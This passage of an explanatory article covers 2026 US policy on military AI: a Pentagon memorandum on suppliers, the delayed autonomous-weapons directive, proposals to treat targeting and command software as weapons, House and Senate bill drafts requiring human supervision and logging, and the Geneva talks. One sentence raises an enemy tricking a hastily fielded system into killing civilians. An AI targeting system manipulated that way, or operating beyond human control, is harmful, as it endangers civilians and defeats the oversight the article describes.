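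Much of the memorandum concerns suppliers. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that this came from the Anthropic dispute. Jessica Tillipman, a federal procurement expert, thinks its effect will depend on the clauses officials write into each contract.

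The memorandum does cover targeting software, because it uses the same broad statutory definition of AI that the "Super Intelligence" order later kept. The memorandum requires agencies to test the AI they adopt and make sure that people can monitor a system's results and correct it. An advantage of the broad definition is that it includes both a planner's software and a drone's image classifier, whatever the directive calls them.

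However, general requirements are easy to neglect. Congress's watchdog found in October that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### The missing revision

By early December, three months after the deadline, there seemed to be no public report of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may have finished a new version without attracting attention. By law, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. The department has said little about how it applies the existing directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous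 weapons policy* (2026).

The revised text has not been published, so predictions about it are guesswork. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested in June that the Pentagon might relax its standards for less risky systems while keeping the requirement for a human in the loop for lethal ones. The current directive contains no such requirement, though it is commonly misread as having one, and anyone who misreads it this way could mistake the rule's absence from a new version for a dramatic change.

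Former officials were fairly calm about the order itself. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum and thought it made sense to update the policy as technology changes. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but too short for an overhaul, and he warned that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, was more worried. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire from both autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. He also raised a threat that the directive's critics seldom mention. An enemy could trick a hastily introduced system into killing civilians in a country that hosts American bases, hoping the country would then expel the Americans. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS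 interviewed him about a week later.

The Pentagon has published more about its plans for using autonomous systems than about its rules for them. In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. An internal memo of 30 November reportedly sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The officials in charge wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers.

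### Counting command software as a weapon

Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to extend its definition to software that commands weapons. Their wording keeps the directive's test but applies it to any agent, whether inside a munition or directing one from elsewhere.

The number of people needed to operate drones gives Bondar and Mande a strong reason to expect such software. One small Ukrainian or Russian attack drone typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. At that rate, 1,000 drones flying at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, and links them with software called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. Delta helps people coordinate, but Bondar and Mande expect this kind of software eventually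 to make decisions all the way from detection to attack.

Their definition would close an important gap. If 500 drones each wait for an order before attacking, each one looks semi-autonomous because it doesn't select its own target. But if the orders come from a program that nobody supervises, the drones and the program together act autonomously in the directive's sense. The Pentagon could perhaps read its current definition this way already, but a clear rule would be safer.

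Under the definition, Maven would not be an autonomous weapon as long as a person approves each strike. Bondar and Mande also describe their proposal more broadly, as covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers, which seems far too broad for a weapons review.

One compromise would be to treat software that recommends targets as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. The software would still not need the senior review, but it would have to go through the directive's tests and legal checks. That seems a sensible minimum, because such software can put a school on a target list.

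Bondar and Mande want the military to experiment with autonomy in exercises now rather than slow down, because Russia is already learning from autonomous drones in combat. This would make their proposal easier for the Pentagon to accept, but they also recommend building more of the software it would regulate.

### Tightening the existing wording

Just Security argues for updating the directive rather than overhauling it. It recommends that the Pentagon set clearer limits on what counts as a group of targets and explain where "agentic warfare" fits. The company Scale AI uses this term for AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear which of the directive's classes, if any, would include such an agent.

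Better wording would help with a drone that has to search for scattered tanks, but it would probably not prevent another attack like the one in Minab. The military seems to have attacked the building it meant to attack but been wrong about what the building was, and no definition of a target group would catch that mistake.

### The defence bills in Congress

The House Armed Services Committee took a more direct approach in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it approved on 5 June. The committee wants the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including planning, target development and weaponeering. Of the proposals, this one best matches the danger, because it depends on what the software affects rather than on whether anyone calls it a weapon.

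The House draft leaves most of the guidelines' content to the Pentagon. The Senate committee's draft, approved five days later, is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place, and it could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also supports wider use of lethal autonomous weapons.

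The requirement for records could be especially useful. After a strike like the one on Minab, investigators would want to know how old the database entry was, whether the software had raised the building's rank and what the approving officer saw. A central collection of near misses might reveal the same fault before anyone died.

The Senate draft is weaker on the human check. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't say in detail what that judgment would involve. If an officer approved every recommendation, it would be hard to tell whether that was because they were all good. The Pentagon could test this by planting 50 known errors among the targets in an exercise and counting how many the officers catch. If they caught only 10, their approval would be a poor safeguard in a real war.

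Combining the House's scope with the Senate's requirements would improve on either draft, but the rules could outlast their purpose. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight by Congress, expects that restrictions will be hard to loosen quickly enough as the software improves. A rule about records and tested reviewers should stay useful longer than one that limits particular techniques, because it would apply just as easily to a better model. As of June, the full Senate had not yet voted on its bill, and the Arms Control Association considered the bill's path through Congress uncertain.

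### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, they assigned a group of experts to draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

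The United States preferred voluntary rules and had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition was enough to prevent treaty negotiations, although the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

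Four months before the conference, Just Security cited disagreement over definitions as an important reason for the slow progress. Governments can even disagree about whether a weapon has already acted autonomously in combat. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

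National interest explains the events in Geneva better than disagreement over wording does. Wording does matter to governments, partly because a country with automatic air defences needs to know whether a treaty would ban them before it can sign. But the UN's guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which is very close to the Pentagon's definition. The American and Russian positions reported from the conference were about whether new binding rules were needed at all, and a perfect definition would not have answered that objection. An unsettled definition is also useful to a government that doesn't want a treaty, because the government can always ask for more discussion.

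The experts may well produce a shared definition by 2028, which would make a treaty easier to write if the large military powers ever wanted one. If the experts adopt the UN's wording, software that recommends targets for a person to approve will still be outside the rules.
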